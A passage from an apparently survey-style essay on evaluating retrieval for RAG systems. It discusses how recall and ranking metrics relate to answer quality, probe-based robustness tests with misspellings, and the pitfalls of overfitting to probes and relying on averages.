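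*ANN Search* (2026) reports almost the opposite for a milder kind of damage. It studies approximate vector search and measures recall as the share of the true nearest vectors that the search returns, whether or not the passages are relevant. Replacing six of the ten nearest passages with the next nearest ones lowered recall from 1.0 to 0.4. On three datasets with human-written answers, this changed one measure of similarity to those answers by at most 1.2% and a language model's grades by less than 1%.

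The two results are compatible because a random chunk is usually useless, while the eleventh-nearest passage is often about the same subject and may contain the same fact. The passage that mattered most may also have been among the four that remained. Losing the passages that contain the answer does lower answer quality, but an alarm based on this kind of recall would exaggerate the harm from a slightly less exact index.

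*Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2026) reports MRR partly on the grounds that moving the right passage from rank 5 to rank 1 has a large effect on the generated answer. Samuel and colleagues did not test MRR, and their results fit this claim only partly. In all seven combinations of system and dataset, counting the facts found in the top 20 results, regardless of order, predicted answer coverage better than a version of nDCG based on the same facts. But their systems could read up to 50 documents, and the first position probably matters more when a system passes only three or five passages to the generator.

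Measures of answer quality also differ from one another. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026) found correlations of 0.61 to 0.84 between several automatic measures, so a ranking metric can't correlate closely with all of them. In *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026), claim recall, a retrieval metric from the RAGChecker toolkit, correlated at almost 0.7 with human ratings of the answers. The paper expresses doubt that how well the metric measures the quality of retrieved documents can alone explain such a strong correlation.

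Relevant documents can also be wrong. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025) tests fact-checking on a collection that contains misleading documents. Retrieving one document per claim returned a misleading one for 21.3% of claims, and retrieving five returned at least one misleading document for 44.8%. Retrieving more documents raises recall, so the standard score can improve while the risk of a wrong answer grows.

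### The case for the warnings and the case against

The best argument for ranking probes is that they make conditional forecasts, such as "if users misspell a word, the score on those queries will fall by about 27%", even if they can't predict when a failure will happen. Engineers can run a probe before release and fix the weakness before it harms anyone. They can also repeat the test every night, because relevance labels for documents are reusable. Generated answers usually need new judgments each time, as Samuel and colleagues point out, which makes testing the complete system slower and more expensive.

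A conditional forecast is also easier to check than an early warning. Users often mistype a query and then enter it again correctly. An operator can collect such pairs from the logs, label the results and compare the loss on these real errors with the loss on artificial ones. If the probe forecasts a loss of 27% and the real loss is 25%, the probe is useful even though it has no measurable lead time. If the real loss is 8%, the artificial errors are too harsh or of the wrong kind.

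One objection is that a probe becomes less useful as a warning once a team trains on it. Suppose a team's probe swaps two letters in a word, and the model's ranking quality falls by 27%. The team adds swapped letters to the training data and the loss shrinks to 5%, but a missing letter still causes a 25% loss. The probe is no longer a good measure of how the model handles spelling errors in general. The search for studies of lead time found no measurements of this effect in ranking models, so its size is unknown.

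A model's probe score can be too high even if the model was never trained on the probe. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good versions of a model and releases the one with the best probe score. If each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.008, the winner's score will be too high by about 1.87 × 0.008 = 0.015 on average. A later test on new queries would then show an average drop of about 0.015, although the model has not changed.

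Teams usually address this by keeping some probes out of development, as Wang did by excluding the monitoring text from every training set. A team could test with swapped letters during development and reserve missing letters for the final check. The gap between the two losses, 5% and 25% in the example, shows how much the improvement depends on which probe is used. Once the team has used the reserved probe to choose between versions, it needs a new one for the final check.

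The other main objection is that averages hide rare failures, including those caused by the small attacks described earlier. They can also hide common changes. Under severe camera noise, the driving model's average error rose only 15%, from 2.00 m to 2.30 m, even though 70.6% of its planned paths moved by more than the 5 m limit. Some moved closer to the correct path and others further away, so the changes partly cancelled out.

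Operators can reduce this problem by reporting how many queries got worse and by testing the most important queries individually. These checks catch only failures that somebody thought to include in the tests. To find the rest, operators still have to read complaints and check a random sample of live results, though some users may encounter a failure first.
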